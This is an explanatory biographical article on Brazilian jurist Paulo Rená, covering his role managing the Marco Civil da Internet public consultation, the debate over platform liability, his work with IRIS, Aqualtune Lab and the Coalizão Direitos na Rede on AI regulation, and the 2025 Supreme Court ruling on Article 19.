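# Paulo Rená: from the Marco Civil consultation to Aqualtune Lab

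## Who is Paulo Rená, and what are Rená's training and posts?

Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém, known as Paulo Rená, is a Brazilian jurist, teacher and digital-rights advocate. Rená is a researcher at IRIS, a research centre in Belo Horizonte. According to the centre's biography, *Paulo Rená da Silva Santarém*, Rená managed the collaborative drafting of the Marco Civil da Internet, the 2014 law that sets out principles, rights and duties for internet use in Brazil. Brazilians still debate what the law requires of online platforms, and Rená has continued to take part in that debate, as a scholar and in civil-society groups, long after leaving the drafting job.

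IRIS places that job in the Ministry of Justice's Secretariat of Legislative Affairs. Serpro, the federal government's data-processing company, covered a talk by Rená and several colleagues in May 2011, and its *Sabedoria das multidões construindo a legislação* also names Rená as the project's manager. Serpro described the role in the past tense, so Rená had left it by then, three years before the law passed.

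### Legal training at the University of Brasília

Rená studied law at the University of Brasília (UnB), the federal university in Brazil's capital, for all three degrees. Brazilians take law as a first degree, and the master's and doctorate that may follow are research degrees. Rená studied for the first degree from 2000 to 2006 and began the master's, in Law, State and Constitution, in 2008. The doctorate is in the same field.

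Biographies differ on whether Rená has finished the doctorate. IRIS lists Rená as a "PhD candidate" with a master's degree. On 6 April 2026, Rená spoke at a public hearing of the Social Communication Council, which advises Brazil's Congress on the media, and the opening slides of *Governança da Internet no Brasil e o avanço do debate regulatório* (Santarém, 2026) list the speaker's degrees as "Doutor e Mestre" (doctor and master).

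The most likely explanation is that the IRIS text is older. If so, Rená completed the doctorate no later than the day of the hearing, but it is hard to tell how much earlier because the IRIS biography is undated. IRIS's *Content from author* lists three posts under Rená's name, dated from 17 January to 21 June 2022, so the connection with the centre goes back at least to January 2022. The posts don't show that Rená was still a candidate that year, because IRIS could have written the biography before them or well after, and research centres are often slow to update their staff pages.

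"Doutor" on the slide is Rená's own description, not a university record. But Rená named the field and the university in front of a body of Congress, so the slide is better evidence of the degree than an undated staff page.

UnB is also home to *O Direito Achado na Rua* ("law found in the street"), a school of legal thought that was part of the setting in which Rená trained. Its adherents hold that law is created not only by legislatures and courts but also by people who organise, struggle for something and come to treat it as theirs by right. *Direito Como Liberdade* ("law as liberty") deals with popular experiences of creating law, and with liberty as a basis for law's legitimacy. The school has produced a long series of books since 1987. UnB's press and the federal council of the Brazilian bar jointly published the tenth volume, *O Direito Achado na Rua*, edited by Sousa Junior, Costa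 and colleagues (2021), so this is hardly a fringe position in Brazilian law.

The eighth volume, from 2016, applied the school's approach to communication and information. A related paper, *Democracy and the new communicational phenomena*, treats both as human rights that social movements build through struggle, with a content that goes beyond their formal side. A conventional lawyer would look to the constitution and the statutes to decide whether Brazilians have a right to communicate. On the paper's view, a right can have force as a claim before any legislature has written it down, and a statute may capture only part of it.

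Movements want incompatible things, so a judge needs some way of deciding which demands count as law. Emphasizing liberty would rule out demands that work by taking freedom away from other people, but the judge would probably still have to decide which demands do that. In disputes over online speech, for instance, both sides tend to say they are defending freedom.

### The court, the classroom and the advisory posts

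Alongside the academic work, Rená is a federal civil servant at the Superior Labour Court (Tribunal Superior do Trabalho, TST), Brazil's highest court for labour cases, according to IRIS. Rená has done the digital work through other institutions.

According to IRIS, Rená is professor of Law, Innovation and Technology at the Centro Universitário de Brasília (CEUB), a private institution in Brazil's capital, and leads a research group on digital culture and democracy. IRIS gives no starting date for either post.

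The slides for another of Rená's talks, *Direitos Digitais*, give some idea of how Rená presents the subject to an audience. They are undated but cite a 2020 decree, so they date from that year or later. The first part is headed "digital constitutionalism", a term for the effort to extend constitutional rights, and constitutional limits on power, to digital life. It covers the history and infrastructure of the internet, electronic electoral law, encryption and human rights, and the Marco Civil.

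The talk then turned to two more statutes, which Rená taught together as parts of a single field. The access-to-information law of 2011 opens up what the state holds under a rule Rená gave as "maximum disclosure": secrecy is the exception, and a person who asks for a document pays nothing and need not explain why. The general data protection law of 2018, which Rená set beside the consumer code and the Marco Civil, restricts what anybody may do with information about a person. The term "digital constitutionalism" appears again in the slides for the hearing of April 2026, this time in reference to the Supreme Court's role in governing the internet.

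IRIS also lists three advisory posts:

- Senior public policy consultant to the Brazilian chapter of the Internet Society, an international non-profit that promotes an open internet. The post covers two topics, encryption and intermediary liability, meaning the rules on when an online service answers in law for what its users post.
- Member of the advisory council of InternetLab, a Brazilian research centre on law and technology.
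- Associate consultant at Veredas – Estratégias em Direitos Humanos, whose name translates as "strategies in human rights".

The Internet Society consultancy is the only one of the three positions whose subject matter IRIS names, and it fits what Rená was publishing in 2022. The January post on the IRIS site was about *portas clandestinas*, a Portuguese rendering of "backdoors", or hidden ways into encrypted systems. The June post defended a view on the constitutionality of the Marco Civil's liability clause. These posts make the description of the consultancy plausible, but they don't establish when it took place.

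According to the same biography, Rená used to head IBIDEM, a digital-rights organisation, and volunteers at Aqualtune Lab, a group working on law, race and technology. IRIS therefore separated past roles from present ones, and it listed CEUB and the three advisory posts as present. The biography may be out of date on those posts, since Rená's doctorate has apparently progressed since it was written. Rená's introductory slide at the hearing in April 2026 used the title "Prof." and named only one affiliation, IRIS. But such a slide is not a full CV, and leaving out CEUB, the court and the consultancies is no evidence that Rená had given them up.

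## How did the Marco Civil consultation work, and what did Rená do in it?

The Ministry of Justice began work on the Marco Civil in 2009 because a computer crime bill, PL 84/1999, was well advanced in Congress and had met heavy opposition. The Senate had approved Senator Eduardo Azeredo's version in 2008, and the Chamber of Deputies was considering it under an urgent procedure. *Direito, democracia e cultura digital* (Brito Cruz, 2015) traces the dispute to 2006, when the bill would have made people register and identify themselves to use the internet. The master's dissertation is based on the consultation's records and interviews with the people who ran it.

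That rule was removed in April 2007, but the bill still made it a crime to obtain or transfer data on a network without the rightful holder's permission, "when required". Opponents pointed out that a browser copies every page it displays, so a strict reader could treat ordinary browsing as an offence. The phrase "when required" arguably allowed a milder reading, but it was unclear how much milder. A petition against the bill had 160,000 signatures by December 2008. Critics called it "AI-5 Digital", after Institutional Act No. 5, the 1968 decree that let Brazil's military rulers punish opponents at will.

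The alternative came from Ronaldo Lemos, who directed the Center for Technology and Society at the law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas (FGV) in Rio de Janeiro. In a 2007 article, Lemos argued that Brazil should establish civil rights on the internet before defining internet crimes (Ferreira, 2014, *Acessando a rede*). In June 2009 President Lula criticised the criminal bill at a free-software forum in Porto Alegre and asked the Ministry of Justice for a civil law instead. The Ministry of Communications would have been the usual choice, but its minister had supported Azeredo's bill as a senator.

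Rená told Brito Cruz that the government had first tried to improve the criminal bill, and that the ministry froze those talks when the protests grew. Rená called the Marco Civil an "institutional" reaction to a reaction from society. Brito Cruz goes a little further and treats the consultation as a political strategy that gave the criminal bill's opponents a place inside a government process and shifted the debate from crimes to rights. The criminal bill stalled during the consultation, though the government's allies in Congress were also holding it back.

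### From a blog to a draft law

In earlier federal consultations, people e-mailed comments to the government and could not read or answer each other's. The Secretariat of Legislative Affairs (SAL), the ministry's unit for drafting laws, wanted participants to argue with each other in public, which required a website. The ministry's technology staff estimated that building one would take two and a half years. Guilherme Almeida, who joined SAL as chief of staff in October 2009, instead set up a blog at culturadigital.br/marcocivil, on a platform that the Ministry of Culture already ran.

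SAL also signed a technical cooperation agreement with Lemos's centre at FGV, whose researchers helped sort the contributions and advised on the text. The two teams launched the site on 29 October 2009.

In the first phase, before there was a bill, the site carried short texts on three themes (individual and collective rights, the responsibilities of intermediaries, and guidelines for government), and people could comment on each text and reply to other comments. The organisers took the themes largely from ten principles that the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, the body that coordinates the internet in Brazil, had published that year. SAL then wrote a draft law of 34 articles, and in the second phase people commented on it clause by clause. Each phase lasted about seven weeks, including extensions.

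*O Marco Civil da Internet* (Capone, Ituassu and colleagues, 2022) counts the comments on the forum, and Brito Cruz counts the participants, including those who commented by e-mail.

| | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29 October to 17 December 2009 | 8 April to 30 May 2010 |
| Text under discussion | Three themes | Draft law |
| Forum comments (Capone and colleagues) | 822 | 1,295 |
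| Individuals (Brito Cruz) | 118 | 152 |
| Organisations (Brito Cruz) | 15 | 35 |

The forum counts add up to slightly more than the total of 2,095 comments that Capone and colleagues give. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 18ª Reunião Extraordinária* (2011), the minutes of a hearing on the planned bill, gives the ministry's own figures as over 2,300 comments and 123,000 visits. The ministry's comment count is probably higher because it includes contributions by e-mail and on Twitter, which the ministry also accepted. Brazilian embassies also sent 34 reports on how other countries regulated the internet.

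The site had no vote count. Under its guidelines, a well-argued comment stood a better chance of being taken into account. A 2010 consultation on copyright law let people endorse comments, and an activist group found that some of the consultation's busiest accounts behaved like automated programs. The lack of votes made the Marco Civil consultation harder to manipulate in that way, and it left the ministry to decide which arguments were good.

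### How the liability rule changed

The second phase produced one large change to the draft, in the rules on intermediary liability. The Ministério da Justiça's *Minuta de anteprojeto de lei para debate colaborativo* (2010), issued that May, includes both the first wording and the new one.

Under the first draft, a restaurant owner who believed a review on a blogging site was defamatory, for example, could send the site a notice giving their full name and identity numbers, the exact location of the review, and a legal reason for removing it. If the site then failed to remove the review within a "reasonable" time, a court could hold it liable for the damage. If the site did remove it, it had to tell the reviewer, who could send a counter-notice accepting sole responsibility for the review. The site then had to restore it. But a counter-notice required the same identifying details as a notice,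 so an anonymous reviewer would have had to identify themselves or find someone else willing to take responsibility.

Under the new wording, a private notice no longer exposed the site to liability. The owner had to go to court, and the site could be liable only if a judge ordered it to remove the review and it missed the deadline. The new wording also dropped the counter-notice, since a judge would now settle the dispute. In both versions, companies that only provide internet access were not liable for users' posts.

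The debate before the change was mostly between two jurists, Marcel Leonardi and Marcelo Thompson. Leonardi objected that a company with no stake in a post would delete it as soon as anybody complained, because deleting costs less than a lawsuit. Private firms would in effect act as judges, he argued, and would remove lawful speech along with unlawful speech.

Thompson replied that a court-order rule would be slow and would flood the courts. Many people who post something unlawful don't want to defend it once they receive a complaint, so a system of notices could resolve those cases without a judge. Thompson also objected to the ministry's draft because it set no time limits for the counter-notice. Other participants went further and wanted platforms to be liable for everything users posted, as a risk of doing business. Some state appeal courts already took that view.

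The counter-notice answers part of Leonardi's objection, because a user willing to sign can get the post back. It helps much less when the user has good reason to stay anonymous or can't afford to be sued. Thompson's point about delay is also serious, since a false accusation can spread widely before a judge reads the file.

The Ministério da Justiça said it changed the wording because comments on and off the site had shown practical difficulties and possible risks to constitutional rights. Almeida told Brito Cruz that after 25 days the two sides had run out of new arguments, so the team crossed out the rule and proposed its opposite to see what people would say. The two accounts are compatible. The team may well have meant the change partly as an experiment, but the court-order rule stayed in the bill that went to Congress.

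Thompson later wrote that Leonardi had drafted the clause and had since become Google's public policy director in Brazil. Leonardi took that job in April 2011, a year after proposing the wording, and Thompson added that he knew of no professional tie between Leonardi and Google at the time of the proposal. As Brito Cruz observes, the rule suits large platforms because it spares them the cost of judging complaints. It also had wide support among the activists who had fought the criminal bill.

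### What Rená did, and what others did

Brito Cruz lists Rená as "gestor da consulta pública" (manager of the public consultation) within SAL. The job was to run the platform day to day and manage the agreement with FGV. Rená was an internet activist and master's student when he took the job. Brito Cruz uses his 2010 dissertation as a source on the campaign against PL 84/1999.

Rená's account isn't the only evidence for his title. Brito Cruz also interviewed Almeida, Daniel Arbix (Almeida's predecessor as chief of staff) and researchers at FGV, and found no significant differences in how they described the division of work. They were all colleagues on the project and had some reason to speak well of it, but no obvious reason to credit Rená with someone else's job.

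The other main roles were as follows:

- Lemos had the original idea and led the FGV team with Carlos Affonso Pereira de Souza.
- Pedro Abramovay headed SAL and was responsible for the consultation as a whole.
- Arbix was chief of staff when the project began. Almeida, who replaced him, found the platform and spoke for the ministry in Congress.
- Staff at the Ministry of Culture built and hosted the site.

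SAL and FGV worked out most of the text together in frequent meetings, but SAL made the most contentious decisions alone. Rená was part of SAL and so probably had some influence on the wording, though it is hard to say how much. In Brito Cruz's account of the liability rule, the main figures are Leonardi, Thompson and Almeida. "Manager" fairly describes Rená's role, but "author of the Marco Civil" would overstate it.

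Rená divides the credit similarly in his own account, tracing the law to three beginnings: Lemos's article, Lula's speech in Porto Alegre, and the work inside SAL that added duties for the state. *A presença do Estado na rede* (Silveiras and Gouvea, 2016) draws on a 2013 interview with Rená to describe two problems with the process, a team that was too small and too little support from the rest of the government.

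The word "collaborative" is more doubtful than the word "manager". The ministry used it in the title of its draft, and Rená said at the 2011 talk covered by Serpro that internet users had "proposed significant changes". But Almeida told Brito Cruz that the consultation was not a structure for writing a bill collaboratively. In Almeida's account, the ministry wanted to hear better arguments but kept its right to write the text alone. The liability rule supports both accounts, because an outsider's argument changed the draft after officials chose to accept it.

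### How well did the consultation work?

Capone and colleagues tested whether arguments from the consultation also appeared in the news and in Congress. They read the 2,095 forum comments and 4,177 tweets carrying the consultation's hashtag, and listed 322 distinct arguments. Three coders then looked for those arguments in 575 news items and 175 speeches in Congress, settling disagreements by consensus.

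They found 229 of the arguments (71%) in the press, 97 (30%) in the Chamber of Deputies and 26 (8%) in the Senate. At least one argument from the list appeared in 82% of the news items, 56% of the Chamber speeches and seven of the eight Senate speeches. The Senate's 8% is low partly because there were so few speeches to search.

The paper doesn't claim that the consultation caused any of this, and that caution is justified. One item on its list is that the constitution protects free expression and that the internet should respect this, which a deputy could easily think of without visiting the site. A search for press coverage from before the consultation found nothing, which makes some influence more plausible but can't show where a particular deputy got an argument. Speakers in Congress also had their own priorities. Content removal, which had taken up so much of the second phase, hardly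 came up in the Chamber and never came up in the Senate.

Participation was narrower than it looks from the totals. Brito Cruz, who compiled the data with the former SAL official Arbix, counted 331 people, organisations and embassies, but only 16 individuals and seven organisations contributed to both phases. Two users posted 541 comments between them. Brito Cruz concludes that these two did not decide the outcome, since they distrusted almost any regulation and the ministry went ahead anyway. One of them did help get a clause on promoting digital content into the bill. Only about a quarter of Brazilian homes had internet access at the time, so most of the population had no easy way to take part.

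Companies and trade associations tended to post in the last days of each phase, when it was too late for anyone to reply, or to write by e-mail. Brito Cruz suspects this was a strategy, though he allows that large organisations may need longer to agree on a position. Silveiras and Gouvea also found that organisations seldom engaged with other people's comments, and that individuals did more to keep the debate going.

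Still, the open format had an advantage over private meetings. Abramovay argued that if the ministry had accepted a request from the internet providers' association in private, everybody would have suspected a deal. In a public debate, other people could see the association's argument and try to rebut it.

Some members of Congress felt left out. The Senado Federal's *Ata da 73ª Reunião* (2010) records a hearing held ten days after the second phase closed, at which Senator Magno Malta, who chaired an inquiry into child abuse online, complained that nobody had invited his committee. Almeida said that the invitation had gone out to the whole of society through the press, and then that the ministry had written to the presidents of both houses, the higher courts and the public prosecutors. The first answer did not satisfy Malta, who asked who "everybody" was. He had a point, because a public website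 mostly reaches people already following the subject, and many of those people had come from the campaign against the criminal bill.

### From the bill to the law

SAL finished its text in 2010, but a new government took office in January 2011 and the ministries had to discuss it again. President Dilma Rousseff sent it to Congress on 24 August 2011 as Bill 2126/2011. Alessandro Molon, the deputy in charge of the bill, held hearings in six cities and put the text online for another round of comments, which brought in about 140 proposed amendments. The bill then came up for a vote at least six times without passing.

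The main obstacle was network neutrality, the rule that companies carrying internet traffic must treat all data alike, whatever its content or source. Telephone companies had taken little part in the debate on the site, but they lobbied hard in Congress, where Eduardo Cunha, a party leader in the Chamber, argued their case. Perhaps the consultation's biggest weakness as a political strategy was that agreement among its participants could not bind a powerful industry that had mostly waited for the next stage.

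In the meantime, PL 84/1999 came back in a much weaker form. Under a deal in the Chamber, Congress was supposed to pass the Marco Civil before the criminal provisions, but it passed the criminal provisions first. In December 2012, Rousseff signed what remained of Azeredo's bill, four of its 23 articles, together with a second law on computer crime.

The Marco Civil finally advanced because of news in 2013 that the United States had been spying on Brazil's government and on Petrobras, the state oil company. The reports drew on documents from Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. Rousseff put the bill under constitutional urgency, a procedure that blocks most other business in a house of Congress if it doesn't vote on the bill within 45 days. Most of the text had little to do with foreign spying, so Congress strengthened the parts on personal data and on applying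 Brazilian law to foreign companies.

Molon also bargained over the liability rule, which became Article 19 and later went before the Supreme Court. The bill left copyright claims to a separate law, as the broadcaster Globo had been asking since the consultation. Lemos defended the copyright deal by saying the bill would otherwise have failed, while some of the activists who had fought PL 84/1999 called it a route to private censorship. For intimate images published without consent, Congress returned to a rule like the one in the ministry's first draft, under which a notice from the person shown is enough to oblige a platform to act. The bill kept network neutrality, with exceptions for technical needs and emergency services. Rousseff signed the Marco Civil as Law 12.965 on 23 April 2014, almost four years after the consultation's second phase closed.

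## What part has Rená played in Aqualtune Lab, Coalizão Direitos na Rede and other groups?

Outside government, Rená has worked in at least three civil-society organisations: IBIDEM, Aqualtune Lab and IRIS. All three belong to Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR), a coalition that defends human rights in digital matters. IBIDEM probably came first, since it is the only one that IRIS lists as a past role. Rená was writing for IRIS by January 2022, and Aqualtune Lab was in the coalition by that June, but it is unclear which of the two Rená joined first.

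### IBIDEM and the coalition

Rená was president-director of IBIDEM (Instituto Beta: Internet e Democracia), the most senior position that IRIS lists for Rená in any of these groups. IBIDEM was still a member of the coalition in August 2025, probably well after Rená had stepped down.

The coalition's members are organisations, so individuals take part through them. It had 51 members in June 2022 and 53 in August 2025, among them consumer associations, university laboratories, a hacker club and the Brazilian branch of a community radio network. Five organisations joined between those dates and three left, one of them ITS-Rio, the institute of Carlos Affonso Souza, who had helped lead the FGV team on the Marco Civil. Rená has a fourth, looser link to the coalition through his seat on the advisory council of InternetLab, which is also a member.

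Much of the coalition's work happens in working groups, each on one subject. The group on AI has two "focal points", who coordinate it and deal with outsiders. The coalition then publishes notes and letters under its own name, and an executive secretary signs for it.

One such note, by Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2023), opposed putting Anatel, Brazil's telecommunications regulator, in charge of online platforms. Members of Anatel's board had argued that the agency was already fighting false news, because it had helped block sites and messaging apps under orders from the electoral court. They added that it was developing AI to find pirate TV boxes on shopping sites. The coalition replied that neither job had anything to do with judging online content or protecting human rights. The coalition seems right about the blocking orders, because a judge had already decided what to block. But few public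 bodies had experience of regulating platforms in 2023, so Anatel's inexperience is a weaker objection than it first appears.

### Aqualtune Lab

Aqualtune Lab almost certainly takes its name from Aqualtune, who in Brazilian tradition was a princess from the Kongo whom slave traders took across the Atlantic. The tradition holds that she escaped in Brazil and became a leader in Palmares, the largest colonial-era settlement of people who had fled slavery. The coalition lists the group as "AqualtuneLab – Cruzando o Atlântico" ("crossing the Atlantic"), which fits the story, while IRIS uses the subtitle "Direito, Raça e Tecnologia" (law, race and technology).

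Oliveira (2023), in *A experiência das iniciativas Cyberxirê e AqualtuneLab*, describes Aqualtune Lab as an anti-racist collective of Brazil's Black movement that works on digital rights. Oliveira sought projects that combined the fight against racism with rights on networks and platforms, and that worked through political training and popular education. The article also covers Cyberxirê, a university research group in Bahia that studies how young people from Candomblé communities use the internet. Oliveira interviewed Natane da Silva Santos, a lawyer and researcher who belongs to Aqualtune Lab and has founded several projects on racial equality in law.

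Technology law needs a group that deals with race partly because a rule can treat everybody alike on paper and still work badly for Black Brazilians. If a bank trains a program on past lending decisions that were harsher on people from mostly Black neighbourhoods, the program may keep rejecting applicants from those neighbourhoods without ever using race as a category. A rejected applicant could ask for a review, but if a second program carries it out, it may well repeat the mistake.

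Santos wrote a 2021 law monograph on this last problem, the effects of not requiring human review of automated decisions under Brazil's data protection law. The monograph was university work, not an Aqualtune Lab publication, but it shows the kind of legal question that the group's members raise.

Oliveira's own answer concerns who gets to describe the problem. The article borrows two ideas from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. "Testimonial injustice" happens when listeners give someone's word less weight out of prejudice. "Hermeneutical marginalisation" is the exclusion of a whole group from the shared concepts a society uses to understand itself. If Black Brazilians have little part in debates on technology, lawmakers may lack the concepts to recognise some harms, however carefully they draft laws.

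On this view, Aqualtune Lab continues the Black movement's long tradition of teaching. The Frente Negra Brasileira, founded in São Paulo in 1931, taught people to read and organised them politically, and the Teatro Experimental do Negro did the same alongside its plays from 1944. Oliveira argues that this kind of teaching is a form of affirmative action, a term that most Brazilians connect with the 2012 law reserving places at federal universities. The article's point is that activists can take affirmative action without waiting for the state.

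This has something in common with *O Direito Achado na Rua*, the school of thought from Rená's university, which also treats social movements as a source of law. But the wider definition makes results harder to measure, because it is much harder to say what a course on digital rights has changed than to count the students who enter a university under a quota. Oliveira's study rests on two interviews with people the author met while looking for partners for a similar project, so it is better evidence of what the groups are trying to do than of how well they do it.

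#### Was Rená a founder?

Some descriptions call Rená a "co-founder" of Aqualtune Lab, while IRIS's biography lists Rená only as a "volunteer member". Both could be true, since a founder may stay on as an unpaid member. But the same sentence of the biography gives Rená's former title at IBIDEM in full, so it would probably have included a founding role at Aqualtune Lab too. The omission is modest evidence that Rená was not a co-founder, though biographies leave things out for many reasons. A founding document or an account by another early member would be much stronger evidence.

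For now "member" is the safer word. The group's founding date is also uncertain, beyond the fact that it existed by June 2022.

### IRIS

IRIS grew out of a network at the Federal University of Minas Gerais and became independent in 2015, according to its *About Us* page. It studies encryption, platform regulation, digital inclusion and AI, among other subjects, and also campaigns, runs courses and helps journalists. Its staff live in various parts of Brazil, which explains how Rená can work for IRIS while holding posts in Brasília.

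Rená's title at IRIS is "scholarship researcher", which normally means that a grant pays for the work. Of all the groups, IRIS has the most direct evidence of what Rená did. In May 2022 it published a post by Rená on the Committee of Jurists, the panel of legal experts that the Senate had asked to draft a text for an AI law. Rená had been invited to address the committee in person a few weeks earlier. The programme, Senado Federal's *Audiências Públicas*, lists Rená on a panel about the foundations and principles of AI regulation on 28 April, and its *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022) records that the chair read out the same name when opening that day's hearing.

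The programme lists Rená as speaking only for IRIS. Neither the coalition nor Aqualtune Lab had a speaker under its own name at any of the 12 panels, though people from at least seven of the coalition's member organisations took part. Rená was not on the separate panel on bias and discrimination, held on 12 May. Rená's appearance therefore should not be counted as Aqualtune Lab's contribution to the hearings.

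Rená also helped write IRIS's submission to the committee that June. *Marco Legal da Inteligência Artificial* (Silva, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2022) lists its six authors alphabetically by first name, so Rená's fifth place doesn't show who did most of the work.

### The coalition's work on AI

The coalition sent the committee a separate submission on 30 June 2022. It had followed AI regulation since 2020, when a deputy proposed Bill 21/2020, a short text of mostly general principles. Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2022) objected that principles without duties or penalties would leave a regulator with nothing to enforce. It wanted the new law to follow the example of the Marco Civil, which its members had helped shape.

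In its submission, the coalition asked for a ban on five uses of AI: facial recognition in public spaces, predictive policing, autonomous weapons, emotion recognition and social scoring (rating people's trustworthiness from their behaviour or personality). It argued that facial recognition makes more mistakes with Black people, and that police data already reflect racism. A system trained on those data leads police to target the same people more, which produces more of the same data. Better software could fix the first problem but would do little about the second, so the case for a ban doesn't depend on the technology staying inaccurate.

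The demand closest to Aqualtune Lab's purpose is that the law make anti-racism a condition of validity for funding, developing or using AI. The coalition based this on the constitution and on an Inter-American convention against racism that Brazil had brought into force that January. AI systems would have to counter racial inequality that comes from treating people's physical or genetic features as a cause of their intellect, culture, behaviour or personality.

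A narrow reading of that duty would miss the bank in the earlier example, because its program never considers race. The coalition admitted that an abstract rule is hard for programmers to apply in their daily work. It also asked for impact reports to identify possible harm to Black people and other groups before a system causes it. These reports would be more likely to reveal the bank's mistake.

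The coalition cited Santos's monograph in the section on human review. Aqualtune Lab's members may well have contributed to these passages, but the submission doesn't credit its sections to particular organisations.

The coalition proposed restrictions in its submission, but it also supported a copyright exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of material. It cited the immunologist Helder Nakaya, who had used photographs of parasites to train a system that detects disease with an ordinary microscope. The coalition argued that the project would probably have been too slow and expensive to carry out if Nakaya had needed permission from the owner of every photograph.

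By August 2023 the committee's draft had become Bill 2338/2023, and the coalition mostly supported it. In the coalition's technical note, Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023) praised the bill for combining the regulation of risks with rights for the people affected. They also reviewed its opening articles clause by clause, asking that the bill name the protection of children, older people, disabled people and other vulnerable groups as one of its foundations, and presume that an individual facing an automated decision is the weaker party. They proposed deleting a principle on the "traceability" of AI decisions, partly because readers might confuse it with proposals to trace people's private messages.

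Two years later the bill was in the Chamber of Deputies, and the coalition sent the committee in charge two short papers, one on rights and one on how to classify risks. In the covering letter, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA* (2025), Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for meetings with deputies later that month and said it had already run a training course on AI for deputies and their staff.

The bill gave people the right to get an explanation, challenge a decision and have a human review it only if the system was classified as high-risk. In its paper on rights, *Pílulas de Conhecimento sobre IA*, Coalizão Direitos na Rede asked for these rights to apply to any system shown to cause danger or actual harm, because nobody can predict every harm when assigning the risk categories.

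The coalition also objected to a clause that waived human supervision of high-risk systems where it was impossible or would take disproportionate effort, as long as the company used effective alternatives. It wanted to keep such systems off the market. That demand is reasonable for a program that decides who receives a welfare benefit, but harder to defend for a safety system that has to react faster than any person could. The proposed wording did not distinguish between the two.

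Rená's name does not appear among the authors, signatories or contacts for any of these texts:

| Coalition text | People named |
|---|---|
| Submission to the Committee of Jurists, June 2022 | Signed by Cynthia Picolo and André Fernandes, focal points for AI, and Fabricio Solagna, executive secretary |
| Technical note, August 2023 | Written by Cynthia Picolo Gonzaga de Azevedo, Gabriela Buarque and José Renato Laranjeira de Pereira, of the research group LAPIN; reviewed by Ladyane Souza and Maria Paula Russo Riva, of Me Representa |
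| Papers and letter to the Chamber, August 2025 | Letter signed by Janaina Spode, executive secretary; Paula Guedes and Fernanda Rodrigues named as focal points for AI |

Guedes was also the working group's consultant. Rodrigues works at IRIS and appears to be the Fernanda dos Santos Rodrigues Silva who wrote the 2022 submission with Rená and four others. So by 2025 IRIS had a leading part in the coalition's AI work, but through Rodrigues, Rená's colleague. Rená may have commented on drafts, as people in member organisations often do, but that would not be enough to attribute the coalition's demands to Rená.

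## What has Rená argued about platforms, encryption and AI law?

Rená has set out personal views on digital law in signed articles, talks and interviews, most of them since 2022. That year, Rená worried that the Supreme Court would change the Marco Civil's rule on platform liability without hearing enough people. By 2026 the court had changed the rule, and Rená was asking Congress to build on its decision.

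### Article 19 and paid promotion

Article 19 generally made a platform liable for a user's post only if the platform ignored a court order to remove it. In IRIS's *Constitutionality of Civil Rights Framework's article 19* (2022), Rená discussed the case that brought this rule before the Supreme Court. The piece has no byline, but IRIS lists it under Rená's name.

In November 2014 Lourdes Pavioto Correa, who lived in the state of São Paulo, sued Facebook over a fake profile that used her name and photos to insult people, including her sister. She asked for the profile's deletion, the IP address behind it and compensation. The first judge granted everything except the compensation. In December 2015 an appeals panel dropped the order to provide the IP address, declared Article 19 unconstitutional and awarded her 10,000 reais because Facebook had left the profile up after she complained. Facebook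 appealed to the Supreme Court, which agreed in 2018 to use the case to decide for the whole country whether Article 19 was constitutional.

Facebook argued that it couldn't delete the profile without a court order, and Rená called this false. Article 19 of the Marco Civil determined when a platform was liable for leaving a post up, but it didn't stop platforms from removing posts. Companies could moderate as they wished and were legally responsible for their own abuses and mistakes.

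Rená was right about the text, but that helps Correa less than it seems to. The appeals panel objected that Facebook, though free to delete the profile, was also free to ignore her until a judge intervened.

The rest of Rená's argument was about procedure. The court had planned a public hearing for March 2020 but cancelled it because of the pandemic. It then scheduled the trial for June 2022 without a new hearing, before taking the case off the calendar. Six outside groups had filed arguments, but Rená thought a question this technical needed a much wider debate, and called a trial without the hearing a "serious risk". The court held a hearing in March 2023. Rená never said outright that the judges should uphold Article 19, but probably wanted them to, since all the warnings in Rená's article were about the effects of changing it.

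Rená took a stricter position on posts that platforms are paid to promote. Fundação FHC's *Regulation of Social Media Platforms and the Marco Civil da Internet* presents a discussion between Rená and Renata Mielli, coordinator of the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee. Rená said that a platform involved in paid promotion "can be required to take on an editorial role" and judge whether the content is suitable. The discussion is undated but probably took place between 2023 and early 2026, because Mielli's biography there mentions 2023 and Rená's still describes him as a "PhD candidate".

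This view is compatible with the 2022 article. Article 19 dealt with damage from content that other people create, but platforms do the promotion themselves. If a company pays to show thousands of older users an advertisement for a fake cancer cure, the platform has taken the money, found the audience, and had a chance to look at the advertisement first.

APC, an international network of internet-rights groups, applies the same reasoning to recommendations as well as paid promotion. This covers much more content, since platforms rank nearly everything their users see. Mielli also went further than Rená's quoted remark, saying that the court-order model had lost some of its meaning for social media because the platforms are no longer neutral intermediaries.

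### The fake news bill and the 2025 ruling

Congress could have settled the matter itself with Bill 2630/2020, the "fake news bill", which dealt with transparency and content moderation on large platforms. In December 2023 Itabira Online, a local news site, reported Rená's remarks on the bill at a seminar in São Paulo. The bill was dormant at the time. Rená expected it to return in 2024 because of the municipal elections, but doubted that proposals made under that pressure would do much good. Rená called preventing disinformation a "fanciful idea" and said the realistic aim was to deal with it responsibly, quickly and safely.

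Rená had doubts about what a law could achieve, but doesn't seem to have opposed the bill. In April 2026 Rená said the bill's failure had left Coalizão Direitos na Rede (CDR) very frustrated, and blamed an unprecedented campaign by internet companies.

Nine days before the Supreme Court took up Article 19 in November 2024, Rená published an article on the court's internet cases. Its title, cited in CELE's *Informe de jurisprudencia*, a survey of case law, described them as "opportunities for digital constitutionalism". That wording is much more positive than "serious risk", and the court had held its hearing by then, but a title is weak evidence that he had changed his mind.

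On 26 June 2025 the court ruled by eight votes to three that Article 19 was partly unconstitutional. According to Chambers' *Brazilian Supreme Court modifies the Internet Civil Framework and expands platform liability*, the majority thought the rule had become too weak to stop disinformation and crime online. Until Congress passes a new law, the court's own rules apply:

- For most unlawful posts, and for fake accounts, a platform can be liable if it fails to act after a private notice.
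- For defamation, a platform is still liable only if it ignores a court order.
- For paid advertisements, boosted posts and networks of bots, the court presumes that the platform is liable even without a notice. The platform can escape by showing that it acted diligently and within a reasonable time.
- For the gravest content, such as terrorism or the sexual abuse of children, a platform is liable for a systemic failure to prevent or remove it. One missed post is not enough.

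Somebody in Correa's position could now make Facebook act on the fake profile without going to court first. The rule on paid promotion is also close to Rená's view, though it's unclear whether Rená expressed that view before or after the ruling.

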